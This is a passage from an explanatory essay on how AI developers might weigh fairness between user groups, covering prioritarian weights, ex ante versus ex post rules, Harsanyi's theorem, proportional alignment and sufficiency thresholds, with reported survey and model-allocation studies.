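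Moore and colleagues ran four versions of the survey with 102 participants each, and collected 216 answers per version to scenarios where the two rules disagreed. Without charts, 116 answers agreed with the product and 37 with the sum, while guessing would give 72 for each. In the versions with charts, between 145 and 165 answers agreed with the product. One chart showed the product as the volume of a box and another showed the sum as an area, but support for the product rose even when participants saw only the sum chart.

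People also strongly preferred the product to maximin where the two disagreed. They preferred it to a penalty on the gap between groups, whatever the size of the penalty, except where the two rules always gave the same answer. Taken at face value, the results rule out both ends of the range and suggest that γ = 1 summarizes these people's views fairly well.

There are reasons not to take them entirely at face value. The $51 proposal wins at any γ above about 0.47, so many of the answers that agree with the product would also agree with a γ of 0.5 or 3. The numbers in the scenarios are also savings, not levels of welfare, so applying the product to them means treating a group that saves $1 as if it had almost nothing. If each group's existing situation were worth just $30 on the same scale, the product would favour the unequal proposal too. Participants may therefore have cared about everybody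 getting a decent share of the *improvement*, which is different from giving priority to people who are badly off.

The survey is also limited by its equal group sizes. The hard part of the dial example is that A outnumbers B nine to one, and the survey had no question about how many people's losses a small group's gain can justify.

Economics experiments often find that people prefer equal shares, but these results too are weaker evidence about γ than they seem. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) reuses ten problems that the economists Herreiner and Puppe gave to people in 2007. In one, three people divide three items and 5 units of money. One division gives everyone a value of exactly 45, and 55.1% of respondents chose it. The division with the highest total gives one person 95, another 40 and the third at most the 5 units of money. Equality lowers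 the total by only 5 units out of 140, so the equal division is the best choice for any γ above about 0.1.

In another problem, the most popular division, which 32.6% of people chose, made everybody exactly equal. Every prioritarian rule rejects this division, whatever the value of γ, and so does leximin, because a different division would have made somebody better off without hurting anyone, and the equal one didn't give the worst-off person as much as possible. About a third of the respondents apparently valued equality itself enough to level down, and a survey that offered them only values of γ would have missed this.

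Other experiments point the opposite way. Moore and colleagues report that Bruner's participants preferred the highest total to maximin, and Weidinger and colleagues mention studies by Frohlich and others in which people liked to combine a guaranteed minimum with a high total. People's apparent preferences depend a lot on which options the researcher offers them.

### Borrowing a number from governments

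Public policy does not give developers a settled answer. In *Prioritarianism in Practice*, Adler and Norheim write that economists have studied prioritarian formulas since the 1970s but that the idea has not yet influenced what governments do. Their book applies it to taxes, health, education, climate policy and the COVID-19 pandemic. They leave the degree of priority to the analyst's judgment, anywhere between the utilitarian rule and leximin.

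Even if a government published weights for rich and poor households, a developer would have to be careful about copying them, because such weights usually apply to money, and money does more for people who have little of it. If welfare is the logarithm of income, an extra pound does four times as much good for a household on £10,000 as for one on £40,000. A government that gives the poorer household's pound four times the weight is therefore being utilitarian, with γ = 0.

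If the government counts the pound eight times as much, the remaining factor of 2 is priority for the worse-off. Converting that factor into a γ requires knowing where zero is on the welfare scale. If a household on £5,000 has zero welfare, the richer household's welfare is three times the poorer one's, so 3^γ = 2 and γ ≈ 0.63. If the zero is at £2,500, the richer household's welfare is twice the poorer one's, and γ = 1. The same official weight therefore gives different values of γ depending on the zero, and neither calculation shows where to set the zero for a chatbot's service.

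### How models divide things up

Developers who replace human labellers with AI feedback may end up with whatever priority the model happens to apply. Moore and colleagues tested GPT-4 on their scenarios, and its choices matched the product rather than the sum even more often than people's did. However, in the simpler set of scenarios, GPT-4 mostly did no better than chance when both rules agreed on the best proposal, so it seems unlikely that it was reliably applying either rule.

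*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models by having each one hand out a long series of questions to 12 smaller models of varying ability. It treated each question as a job that benefits the model that receives it. It measured efficiency by correct answers relative to cost, and fairness as one minus the Gini coefficient of the number of jobs each smaller model received. The overall score was the product of the two.

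Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian leaning. Their own baselines suggest a less flattering reading:

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives each job to whoever has had fewest | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Favours the most cost-effective recipients | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
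| GPT-5-High (worst model) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

A committed utilitarian would have copied the cost-effective strategy, which was far more efficient than any of the 20 models. Random allocation had a better overall score than 15 of them. The models produced a lot of inequality for little gain in efficiency, which looks more like poor allocation than a principled choice of γ = 0. Shi and colleagues found one likely cause: some highly rated chat models relied too much on the recipients' initial descriptions and too little on their actual performance.

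The models' priorities were also easy to shift. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its fairness score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Promising rewards for equal distributions or threatening penalties for unequal ones raised fairness scores by 0.08 on average across ten models and usually lowered efficiency.

Hosseini and Khanna found something similar with four models from 2024. In the problem where a third of people chose perfect equality, GPT-4o proposed that division once in 100 attempts and the other three models never did. But when the researchers listed the possible divisions and asked which was fairest, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the equal one more than 80% of the time. When proposing their own divisions, the models tended to give each item in turn to whoever valued it most, which rarely produces equality. Their proposals therefore mainly reflected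 how they searched for an answer rather than which division they would pick as fairest.

Developers have since replaced all of these models, and newer ones may well be better at the arithmetic. But a developer still can't infer γ from a model's behaviour without checking whether the value holds when the wording or format changes.

### Whether the majority should decide

γ determines how much a minority's interests count against the majority's, so it is awkward to put to a vote. Still, if a large, careful survey found that most people favour a particular γ, Weidinger and colleagues give a good reason to take that seriously. They argue that developers shouldn't impose their own moral beliefs through a technology that affects everyone.

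Raising γ from 0 to 1 leaves each member of group A worse off by 0.04 and each member of group B better off by 0.20. If people know which group they are in and vote in their own interests, group A will choose 0. The veil of ignorance is supposed to prevent this, and Weidinger and colleagues' results suggest that it helps, but real voters know whether they speak English, and therefore which group they are in.

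Even if voters were impartial, somebody would still have to combine their answers. Suppose 60% of people favour γ = 0.5 and 40% favour γ = 3. The median is 0.5 and the average is 1.5. Averaging the exchange rates they would accept between people at 0.9 and 0.3 gives about 11.8, which corresponds to a γ of 2.25. To choose among these numbers, the developer needs a rule for how much a minority's opinion should count, which is nearly the same question the voters were asked.

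A more basic objection is that if people in group B have a claim to extra weight because the model serves them badly, they don't lose it because group A disagrees. Nor can group B create such a claim just by asserting it. Popular opinion is useful evidence when people are impartial and understand the question, but they may not be impartial or understand it. In Moore and colleagues' survey without charts, when the same proposal was best under both rules, respondents picked it only 42% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

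A vote behind something like a veil of ignorance seems a fair way to settle questions that argument leaves open, such as whether γ should be 1 or 2. It is a much worse way to decide whether group B has any claim to extra weight at all, because most of the voters would be people who would lose out if the claim were accepted.

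## Averages over many answers and the fairness of each answer

So far, each group has had one welfare number, its average over everything the model does for it. But a language model answers many different questions, and it can answer the same question differently each time because it chooses its words partly at random. A developer who wants to give extra weight to the worse-off has to decide whether to apply that weight to a group's average welfare or to its welfare from each answer.

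This choice did not come up in the dial example because the middle setting gives both groups 0.75, while flipping a coin between the two ends would give each group only 0.5 on average. Many compromises are worse. Suppose two equally large groups want opposite answers to a question. One answer gives the groups welfare of (1, 0), another gives (0, 1), and a bland compromise gives (0.45, 0.45).

### Two places to apply the priority

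Ex ante prioritarianism takes each person's expected welfare first, then applies the prioritarian function g:

ex ante score = g(E[u₁]) + … + g(E[u_N]),

where E means the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. Ex post prioritarianism applies g to each possible outcome first and averages afterwards:

ex post score = E[g(u₁) + … + g(u_N)].

Here are the scores with g(u) = √u, which ranks outcomes the same way as the power function with γ = 0.5. Each group counts as one person.

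| Policy | Expected welfare | Ex ante score | Ex post score | Plain total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the first answer | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flip a coin between the first two | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| Always give the compromise | 0.45 and 0.45 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 0.9 |

The ex ante rule ranks the coin flip higher because both groups can expect slightly more from it, while the ex post rule ranks the compromise higher because the coin always leaves one group with nothing. The ex post rule would reject the compromise only if it gave each group less than 0.25.

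### What an average can hide

MaxMin-RLHF maximizes the lowest *average* reward of any group, so it is an ex ante rule. A model can satisfy it by favouring different groups on different topics. If medical and legal questions are equally common, the model could give one group the answers it prefers on medicine and the other group the answers it prefers on law. Both groups would average 0.5, which beats the compromise, but every answer would leave one group at 0.

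How bad this is depends on who asks which questions. If everyone asks about both topics, each person's gains and losses roughly cancel out. But if the group members who need medical answers are mostly not the ones who need legal answers, some get everything and others get nothing, and the group's average of 0.5 describes none of them.

Random answers raise the same issue. Prioritarians usually care about a person's lifetime well-being, which suggests applying g to a person's total rather than to each answer. Suppose the model flips a new coin for each question, and a person's questions all matter equally. Applying g to each person's average then gives coin flipping an ex post score of 1 for one question, 1.21 for two and 1.36 for five, which is higher than the compromise's 1.34.

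So the two rules agree more often than the single-answer example suggests. They disagree mainly about rare, high-stakes answers, such as advice on a deportation notice, and about random choices that affect everything at once, such as which of two trained models to release.

### Why no prioritarian rule can have both advantages

Each rule violates a principle that seems hard to deny. Under *State Dominance*, one option is better than another if it has a better outcome however the uncertainty turns out. Under *Ex Ante Pareto*, two options are equally good if they give each person equally good prospects, and one is better than the other if it gives somebody better prospects and nobody worse ones.

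The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on prioritarianism proves that no prioritarian rule can satisfy both. The proof needs only two people and two equally likely states of the world:

| | Option P, state 1 | Option P, state 2 | Expected under P | Option Q, either state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 80 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Dave | 20 | 80 | 50 | 50 |

The Pigou-Dalton principle favours an even split of the same total, so 50 each is better than 80 and 20. Q is therefore better in both state 1 and state 2, which makes it the better option under State Dominance. But Carlie and Dave each expect 50 from either option, so the options are equally good under Ex Ante Pareto.

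The conflict doesn't depend on an exact tie. With the square root, giving one person 80 and the other 20 is as good as giving each of them 45. Giving each person 49 for certain is therefore better than P in both states, even though each person's expected amount is higher under P.

Leximin and the rank-weighted rules also satisfy Pigou-Dalton, so they face the same conflict.

In the example with three answers, the ex ante rule violates State Dominance because it recommends the coin flip even though it ranks both possible results below the compromise. A developer who followed it would regret the choice whichever side came up. The ex post rule violates Ex Ante Pareto instead, because it picks the compromise even though both groups would expect to do better with the coin flip.

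### Harsanyi's theorem

Utilitarians have used this conflict to argue for their own view, based on the aggregation theorem that Harsanyi proved in 1955. The theorem assumes that each person's good under risk is measured by their expected utility, that society also ranks options by expected value, and that its ranking respects Ex Ante Pareto. It follows that an outcome's value is a weighted sum of people's utilities, in which each person's weight stays the same however well or badly off they are. If the ranking also treats everyone alike, the weights are equal and the rule is utilitarian.

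With two people, the reasoning is short. Let V be the value of an outcome. A coin flip between (80, 20) and (20, 80) gives each person an expected 50, so by Ex Ante Pareto it is exactly as good as a certain (50, 50):

½V(80, 20) + ½V(20, 80) = V(50, 50).

If it makes no difference who is who, the two values on the left are equal, so V(80, 20) = V(50, 50). The same argument works for any other split of 100, so only the total can matter.

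This is a serious argument because it starts from consistency under risk and respect for what is good for each person, without assuming how to trade one person's interests against another's. Priority for the worse-off is incompatible with the combination of the two. But utilitarians avoid the conflict only by denying that 50 each is better than 80 and 20. In the example with three answers, they rank the coin flip above the compromise but no higher than always giving the first group what it wants.

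### Rejecting Ex Ante Pareto

Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, replies that Ex Ante Pareto is false. He imagines two strangers, Tom and Ted. One is at 10 and the other at 80, and each is equally likely to be the badly off one. We can either raise the badly off person from 10 to 20 or raise the well-off person from 80 to 91. Each stranger's expected level is 50 if we help the badly off person and 50.5 if we help the well-off one.

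Parfit thinks we should still help whoever is at 10. If we knew it was Tom, we would help Tom, and Parfit sees no reason why forgetting the name should change that. He thinks Ex Ante Pareto seems compelling because people confuse it with the claim that we shouldn't do what would *actually* be worse for everyone. Helping the badly off person is worse in expectation for both men, but we know it will actually be better for one of them, the one in greater need.

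Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) give a more systematic version of this reply in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* In their example, a stranger named Teresa can give two children who are going blind one of two medicines. The first leaves both children considerably impaired, with a welfare of 0.8 each. The second fully restores one child's sight, for a welfare of 1, and leaves the other at 0.65, and each child is equally likely to be the one cured. Each child's expected welfare is 0.825 with the second medicine, so a guardian who knew no more than Teresa would choose it.

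But suppose Teresa could find out which child would be lucky. If she gave enough weight to the worse-off, she would choose the first medicine whatever she learned. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that a rational person who already knows what they would choose with full information should choose it now. They add that unanimous support from guardians carries little weight when it comes only from ignorance, since one guardian would object if they knew the facts.

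Someone who already accepts priority for the worse-off has a good reason to keep State Dominance and give up Ex Ante Pareto, but a utilitarian does not. With full information, a utilitarian would still choose the second medicine, because its total is higher (1.65 versus 1.6).

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve give the real-world example of a US task force that decided in 2009 not to recommend routine mammograms for women in their forties. It judged that for each woman the expected harms slightly outweighed the expected benefits, although screening would have considerably helped those with undiagnosed cancer. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that an agent hired by each person to serve their expected interests may have good reason to follow Ex Ante Pareto, but think that public officials also have duties of justice. An AI developer seems to fall between a hired agent and a public official, since its assistant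 works for each user but its training decisions set one policy for everybody.

### Changing what counts as good for a person

Prioritarians can also keep Ex Ante Pareto by dropping the Bernoulli premise, as they do in their argument from the veil of ignorance. Suppose a gamble's value for a person is the average of √u instead of average welfare. The coin flip between the first two answers is then worth 0.5 to each person and the compromise is worth √0.45 ≈ 0.67, so the compromise is the better prospect for everyone. Ex post prioritarianism then satisfies both principles, and adding up plain welfare violates Ex Ante Pareto.

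This avoids the conflict only if people's caution about their own welfare follows exactly the same curve as the priority given to the worse-off.

It also depends on how one measures welfare. If one measures it by the gambles people would accept, the Bernoulli premise is true by definition, so nobody can drop it. McCarthy observes that early prioritarians had in mind a scale unrelated to risk, whereas Parfit's 2012 article in effect uses the gamble-based one. Sen and Weymark had made the related complaint that Harsanyi hadn't shown that the utilities in his theorem, which come from gambles, measure what utilitarians traditionally mean by welfare.

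Developers can't easily settle this from their data. Labellers usually choose between two answers they can read in full, so their choices show very little about how much risk they would accept.

### When only one person is affected

In *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) raise another objection to prioritarianism. The encyclopedia entry illustrates it with Anandi, who will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal probability, and needs treatment before anyone knows which.

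| Treatment | Welfare if severe | Welfare if slight | Expected welfare | Average of √u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.32 |
| For the slight impairment | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2.29 |

Under the ex post rule, Anandi should be treated for the severe impairment, even though the other treatment has a higher expected benefit for her and nobody else is involved. Under the same rule, a doctor should also treat the severe impairment when two people are certain to have one impairment each, and the choice is between raising one person from 2 to 4 and the other from 7 to 10. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the cases are morally different because Anandi can accept a risk for her own possible gain, but the person at 2 gets nothing from somebody else's gain.

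Otsuka (2012), in *Prioritarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, splits this into two complaints. Prioritarians ignore a justification one could offer Anandi in terms of her own interests, and they ignore that different people's claims can compete.

Parfit answers that caution on Anandi's behalf would be reasonable if she were unconscious, but that if she could tell us what she wanted, we should respect her wishes. He also argues that Otsuka and Voorhoeve's distinction is hard to defend. Whether Ted exists makes no difference to Tom, because Tom's chances are the same either way. If Tom still has a complaint despite a higher expected welfare when Ted is there, Parfit doesn't see why he wouldn't have one when he is alone.

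Otsuka has a good reply to this. Expected welfare is a reasonable guide when we have nothing better, but with Tom and Ted we have a better one, because we know that one of them will be badly off and that we can help him. Teresa's argument likewise doesn't apply to Anandi, since the best treatment for her depends on which impairment she develops.

Some prioritarians therefore use their rule only for conflicts between people. The encyclopedia entry also describes a rule that replaces each outcome with the welfare level that would be just as good if everyone had it, then averages those levels. When only one person exists, this rule ranks options by that person's expected welfare. It still satisfies State Dominance, but its ranking can change with the welfare of people whom the choice can't affect.

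### When a model should ask a question

A chatbot faces a case like Anandi's when a user reports a fault that could have two causes and neither the user nor the chatbot has the information to tell which it is. More often, the user has information that the model lacks, such as whether they are a beginner. Otsuka and Voorhoeve's objection is weak in these cases. The model may assign a 90% chance that the user is an expert, but the beginners are real people who gain nothing from answers that suit experts.

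*When to Ask a Question* studies that situation with an ex post rule. Each user has n yes-or-no preferences about an output, such as a holiday plan. Users come from two clusters with opposite tastes, and each preference then flips with some probability below one half. The model asks about k of the preferences and guesses the rest, so that

utility = n − k − (number of wrong guesses).

A question therefore lowers the user's utility as much as one wrong guess does. The developer applies the power function to each user's utility and maximizes the average.

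At γ = 0, the model tailors its answer entirely to the user's most likely cluster. If one cluster is small enough, even one question is more trouble than it's worth for the average user, so the minority gets what the majority wants. At higher γ, the model hedges by mixing features that suit each cluster.

Maximizing the ex post score never requires choosing an output at random, because a random mixture's score is the average of its outputs' scores and so can't be higher than the best one's. The same is true of the coin flip and the compromise.

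In the model, as γ rises and the badly served get more priority, the best number of questions can increase at first but eventually falls back to zero. This happens because a user gets zero utility if every guess about them is wrong. With no questions and ten preferences, only one of the 1,024 possible combinations gets zero, and the guesses can be chosen so that it's the rarest. With three questions, there are eight possible sets of replies, and for each set one combination of the remaining seven preferences gets zero, which makes eight combinations in total.

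The result was different with real preferences and a smaller penalty for each question. The researchers used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counted each person's top two as likes, and set the penalty for a question at 0.3 times the penalty for a wrong guess. The best number of questions was four at γ = 0, nine at γ = 5 and all ten at γ = 10. Asking all ten gave every user a score of 10 − 3 = 7, whereas with the original penalty every user would have scored 0.

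So the number of questions a fair-minded developer should want depends heavily on how much the questions bother users. The study assumes that they bother everyone equally, but they probably bother people more if they type slowly or write in a second language. The study also didn't use a language model, so it supports the reasoning more than any particular number of questions.

### A fair chance of getting your way

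The ex post rule gives the coin flip a score of 1, the same as always giving the first group its preferred answer. This is awkward because many people would say that if one group has to lose, both should at least have a chance of winning.

Parfit agrees. If doctors can save only Jack or Jill, and whoever they save will live to 80 while the other dies at 40, he thinks the doctors should toss a coin. The toss gives each patient a life expectancy of 60, instead of giving one 80 and the other 40. He therefore proposes a hybrid view, on which benefits and chances of benefits matter more the worse off people are or can expect to be.

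Parfit doesn't say exactly how to balance the two. If a developer took a weighted average of the ex ante and ex post scores, the coin flip would rank above always favouring one group as long as the ex ante score had any weight. It would rank above the compromise only if that weight were more than about 82%.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve distinguish two reasons for using a lottery. It may prevent favouritism, in which case a decision-maker whom everyone knows to be impartial doesn't need one. Or a chance may itself be a share of something valuable, so losing a fair draw is less unfair than never having had a chance. They don't choose between these views. If the second is right, they would include whether people had a fair chance in the description of each outcome, which lets a lottery matter without violating State Dominance.

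*Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2010) describes a further problem with the ex ante rule. Once the coin has landed, the loser's chance is gone and expectations are unequal again, so the rule seems to recommend another toss, and then another. The usual answer is to assess people's chances at one fixed time, so that an earlier toss still counts.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a training method that makes the probability of each answer reflect the size of the group that prefers it. They start from a case where 50.1% of people prefer one answer and 49.9% prefer another. Ordinary RLHF without a drift penalty gives the first answer every time. Their standard, population-proportional alignment, requires the probability of each group's favourite answer to be at least some fraction α of the group's share of the population. At α = 1, a group with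 30% of the people gets its favourite 30% of the time.

The labeller lottery would achieve this exactly, but pooled comparisons don't show how many people rank each answer first. The method instead uses an upper limit on the share of people who do. People who rank an answer first choose it in every comparison that includes it, so their share can't exceed that answer's lowest win rate against any rival. The method then gives each answer a probability proportional to its limit.

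Suppose everyone in the three-answer example ranks the compromise second. Every comparison then ties, every limit is 0.5, and each answer appears a third of the time. Because the compromise takes a third, each group gets its favourite a third of the time instead of half, so α = 2/3. Kim and colleagues prove that, with M possible answers, no method based on pooled comparisons can guarantee an α above 2/M, which is also 2/3 for three answers.

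Proportionality can greatly reduce overall popularity. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, people preferred RLHF's recommendation to a random film 78% of the time, but α was 0. The proportional method raised α to 0.49 and lowered the win rate to 60%. Kim and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to answer invented questions about favourite colours. Their method raised α from 0 under DPO to only 0.09, while the win rate against the original model fell from 86% to 62%. The differences were much smaller on more realistic prompts, partly because another model had to judge which group each answer suited.

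Proportional influence is also different from priority for the worse-off. If the groups in the three-answer example were 90% and 10% of users, exact proportionality would give the smaller group an expected welfare of 0.10, as the labeller lottery did on the dial. That is more than the zero they would get from a utilitarian developer, but far less than the 0.45 from the compromise. Their share of the answers would still be 10% even if a bad answer did them ten times as much harm.

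## Securing enough for every group

With the dial at 0.1, group A has a welfare of 0.99 and group B has 0.19. A sufficientarian would consider helping B urgent if 0.19 is not enough. If it is enough, then on the purest version of the view, B has no special claim to more, however far ahead A is.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt started the modern debate in 1987 with what he called the doctrine of sufficiency. Knight, in *Enough Is Too Much*, summarizes it as the claim that providing enough is the only distributive goal. Frankfurt had money in mind. On his account you have enough if you are content, or could reasonably be content, with having no more than you do. You might still enjoy having more. Shields (2012), in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, quotes Frankfurt's explanation, which is roughly that if something is wrong with your life, too little money isn't the reason. (Temkin complains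 that most of Frankfurt's arguments attack a straw man, since egalitarians readily agree that gaps in money don't matter in themselves.)

Paula Casal, a critic of the view, later split it into two claims. The positive thesis is that it is important for people to live above some threshold, free from deprivation. The negative thesis is that once everyone does, equality and priority no longer matter. Many people accept only the positive thesis, wanting a guaranteed minimum but also caring about what happens above it.

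### Four rules with a threshold

Naming a threshold t doesn't yet tell a developer how to rank two models, because it leaves open what to do when some people will fall short. The simplest rule is headcount, which prefers the model that gives more people a welfare of at least t. Another rule adds up how far people fall short,

max(0, t − u₁) + … + max(0, t − u_N),

and prefers the model with the smallest total.

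The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines two more elaborate rules, each with a main score and a tie-breaker. The lexical sufficientist ranking, which follows Roger Crisp, has the main score

g(min(u₁, t)) + … + g(min(u_N, t)),

where g is a concave function like the prioritarians'. Taking the minimum ignores whatever a person has above the threshold. If two models tie, the ranking goes by max(u₁, t) + … + max(u_N, t), which ignores differences below it. So the rule is prioritarian below the threshold and utilitarian above it, and no gain above the threshold can make up for a loss below. ("Lexical" refers to the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.)

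Prioritarianism with a lexical threshold has the same main score but also applies g in the tie-breaker, so it also favours the worse-off above the threshold.

Here is where each rule puts the dial, with g(u) = ln u:

| Rule | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Anywhere from 0.29 to 0.71 | Anywhere from 0 to 0.45 |
| Total shortfall | Anywhere from 0.29 to 0.71 | 0.45 |
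| Lexical sufficientist | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Prioritarian with a lexical threshold | 0.29 | 0.45 |

With a threshold of 0.5, B has enough when (1 − x)² is at most 0.5, so x must be at least 0.29. If the first two rules break ties by average welfare, all four rules give x = 0.29, where A has 0.91, B has 0.50 and the average is 0.87. The prioritarian version gives a higher x only if γ is above about 2.2. At γ = 10, it gives x = 0.43, the same as without a threshold.

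The two groups can't both have 0.8, because A needs x to be at most 0.45 and B needs it to be at least 0.55. If the goal is to maximize the number of users who have enough, every x up to 0.45 ties at 90% of users. Breaking the tie by average welfare sets x back to 0.1, which leaves B at 0.19. Minimizing the total shortfall instead sets x to 0.45, where A has exactly 0.80 and B has 0.69.

The highest welfare both groups can have at once is 0.75. If a developer using a headcount raises the threshold from 0.75 to 0.76, the groups can no longer both reach it, so the developer gives up on B, whose welfare drops from 0.75 to 0.19. Under total shortfall, the same change lowers B's welfare only to 0.74. Combining a high threshold with a headcount can therefore leave a minority worse off than having no threshold.

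### Helping whoever is nearest

Headcount also has a problem when no one is permanently stuck below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a developer can raise either one person from 0.49 to 0.50 or another from 0.10 to 0.49. Headcount favours the first option, since the second person would still fall short. Knight calls this the inverted priority objection, because the rule can favour a tiny benefit to the better-off of two deprived people over a much larger one to the worse-off.

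A company could easily neglect the languages it serves worst. If a team's target is the number of languages that pass a quality test, the quickest way to meet it is to work on the languages that almost pass and ignore those furthest from passing.

Counting how many people have enough makes sense when having too little is as bad as having nothing, as with a dose of medicine too small to work. The same may be true of a translated court form. But for most of what a chatbot does, an answer that gets half the meaning across is better than none.

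Total shortfall avoids the inversion, because the first option reduces the total by 0.01 and the second by 0.39. But by this measure, a move from 0.10 to 0.20 is no better than one from 0.40 to 0.50. The two lexical rules distinguish these moves, and with g(u) = ln u, the first counts about three times as much as the second. Crisp and another defender of sufficiency, Robert Huseby, give more priority to people further below the threshold, so the objection applies to Frankfurt's original doctrine but not to theirs.

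### Inequality among people who have enough

The opposite complaint is that the view ignores too much above the threshold. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, quotes Casal's example of a hospital that already gives every patient enough medicine, food and comfort. When the hospital receives a lavish donation of visitors' rooms, delicious meals and films, its administrators arbitrarily give it all to a few patients. That seems unfair even though every patient has enough.

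Crisp defends indifference above the threshold with his Beverly Hills case. We can give fine wine either to 10 Rich people, raising each from 80 to 82, or to 10,000 Super-rich people, raising each from 90 to 92. Crisp says it would be somewhat absurd to insist on the Rich. He draws the stronger conclusion that once people are well enough off, being worse off than somebody else gives them no priority at all. He argues that priority comes from compassion, and that an impartial spectator feels none for people whose lives are good enough.

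Most prioritarians can favour the 10,000 Super-rich over the 10 Rich. At γ = 1, a benefit to a Rich person counts 1.12 times as much as one to a Super-rich person, so the 10 Rich count for about as much as 11 Super-rich. Favouring the 10 Rich would require a γ of nearly 60. The case is therefore a problem for leximin, but it is a problem for most prioritarians only if the stronger claim is true.

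One of Temkin's two replies to that claim is that the labels are misleading. "Rich" and "Super-rich" bring to mind film stars with more money than they can use. Such people are presumably about equally well off, so an egalitarian sees no reason to favour one over another. Crisp stipulates that the numbers measure welfare, but our intuitions may not reflect that.

Temkin also answers with a cleaner case. His daughters, Andrea and Becky, both have wonderful lives, but Andrea's is slightly better in every respect. She is even lucky enough to find a $20 bill on her walk every week, and Becky never does. If Temkin saw a bill on the path, he would cover it with his foot until Andrea had passed, so Becky could find it. He thinks it's unfair that Becky is worse off through no fault of her own, though he feels no compassion for her and she isn't envious.

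This seems to show that priority can still matter when compassion no longer applies, though only as a small reason to favour Becky when nobody loses by it. A critic could also attribute the intuition to a father's wish to treat his daughters alike. The encyclopedia gives an example with more at stake. Suppose a hundred years of life is enough, and a drug could either let half the population live 300 years and the other half 100, or let everyone live 200. The lexical sufficientist ranking treats these outcomes as equally good, but many people would find the equal division clearly better.

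Shields keeps the threshold but drops the indifference. His shift thesis says that once people have enough, our reasons for benefiting them further change, but don't necessarily disappear. In the exact version, which Knight quotes, there is a discontinuity "in the rate of change of the marginal weight" of those reasons. On a graph, the weight a prioritarian gives a small benefit falls smoothly as welfare rises, while under the shift thesis the curve has a kink at the threshold.

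For example, the weight could be (0.5/u)² below a threshold of 0.5 and 1 above it. The weight is continuous at 0.5, but its slope changes abruptly from −4 to 0. This rule puts the dial at 0.19, where B has 0.34. So a rule can satisfy the shift thesis and still leave B short of the threshold when reaching it would take too much from A.

### When enough is too much

Rules that give absolute priority to people below the threshold face a more serious problem, which Knight calls the excessiveness objection. He sets the threshold at 100 and gives four cases:

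| What the rule ignores | Option it rejects | Option it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The size of a loss | 200 and 99 | 100 and 100 |
| The number of people who lose | Ten people at 200, one at 99 | All eleven at 100 |
| Responsibility and desert | People who worked hard at 200, people who chose to do nothing at 99 | The first group at 100, the second at 200 |
| Distribution above the threshold | 200, 200 and 99 | 300, 100 and 100 |

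In the first two cases, people lose half their welfare so that one person can gain a hundredth. The verdict in the second case would be the same with billions of people instead of ten. The third case matters less for language models, since nobody chooses their mother tongue. The fourth undermines a common reply to the hospital example, that one can add a concern for equality above the threshold. Under a lexical rule, that concern applies only after the rule has done all it can for people below the threshold, and by then the choice of 300, 100 and 100 is already settled.

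Crisp can partly answer this because he exempts trivial benefits from absolute priority, and going from 99 to 100 may be trivial. But at some size, a slightly larger benefit must stop being trivial and suddenly outweigh all benefits above the threshold, so his view still has an implausible jump, in a different place.

Huseby argues that absolute priority has the advantage of preventing many minor disappointments from outweighing one person's excruciating pain. Knight responds with the example of a new airport that could replace a shabby terminal. It would give ten million passengers a year shorter queues and nicer surroundings, but a handful of construction workers would probably suffer serious injuries. Knight thinks building it would still be justified. The example is less decisive than he suggests, because the workers accept the risk in return for pay, but he is right that a sufficientarian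 who ignores responsibility can't explain the case that way.

A threshold of 0.5 looks quite moderate on the dial. At x = 0.29, A loses 3.7 units in total for each unit B gains, a trade that a prioritarian with γ ≈ 2.2 would also accept. But the rule would require the same result however much the others lost. If B were one user in a million, moving the dial from nearly 0 to 0.29 would make the others lose about 172,000 units in total for each unit B gained. That is roughly half their loss per unit under maximin, and each of them would keep 0.91 instead of 0.75, but it's still a large loss.

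A threshold fixes what B gets, however much A loses as a result. With γ, we instead choose how much a gain counts at each level of welfare, and B's level then depends on how much A would lose by raising it. Someone who objects to unlimited losses for A can limit how much more B's gains count. If a benefit to a member of B below the threshold counts at most three times as much as one to a member of A, the dial stops at 0.25 and B gets 0.44.

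Knight recommends a compromise of this sort, weighted sufficientarianism, which treats having enough as very important but lets other things outweigh it. He admits that the weights must be chosen carefully. If units below the threshold of 100 count 101 times as much as those above it, (200, 99) scores 20,199 and (100, 100) scores 20,200, so the rule still picks (100, 100), the choice he objects to. A weighted sufficientarian must also justify a threshold, a curve for priority below it, and a weight for reaching it, which is more than a prioritarian has to justify.

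### Is the threshold arbitrary?

Critics ask why the threshold should be 0.50 and not 0.49. They say that the things we care about, such as well-being or the ability to run one's own life, come in degrees, with no point at which their importance suddenly changes. Casal finds it strange that gaining one more unit could take a person from absolute priority to none.

Timmer points out that Rawls's theory has the same problem as sufficientarianism. Rawls gives basic liberties absolute priority over fair opportunity, so people suddenly lose their claim to come first once their liberties are secure. But this comparison hardly justifies sudden drops in priority, since one can reject Rawls's absolute priority too.

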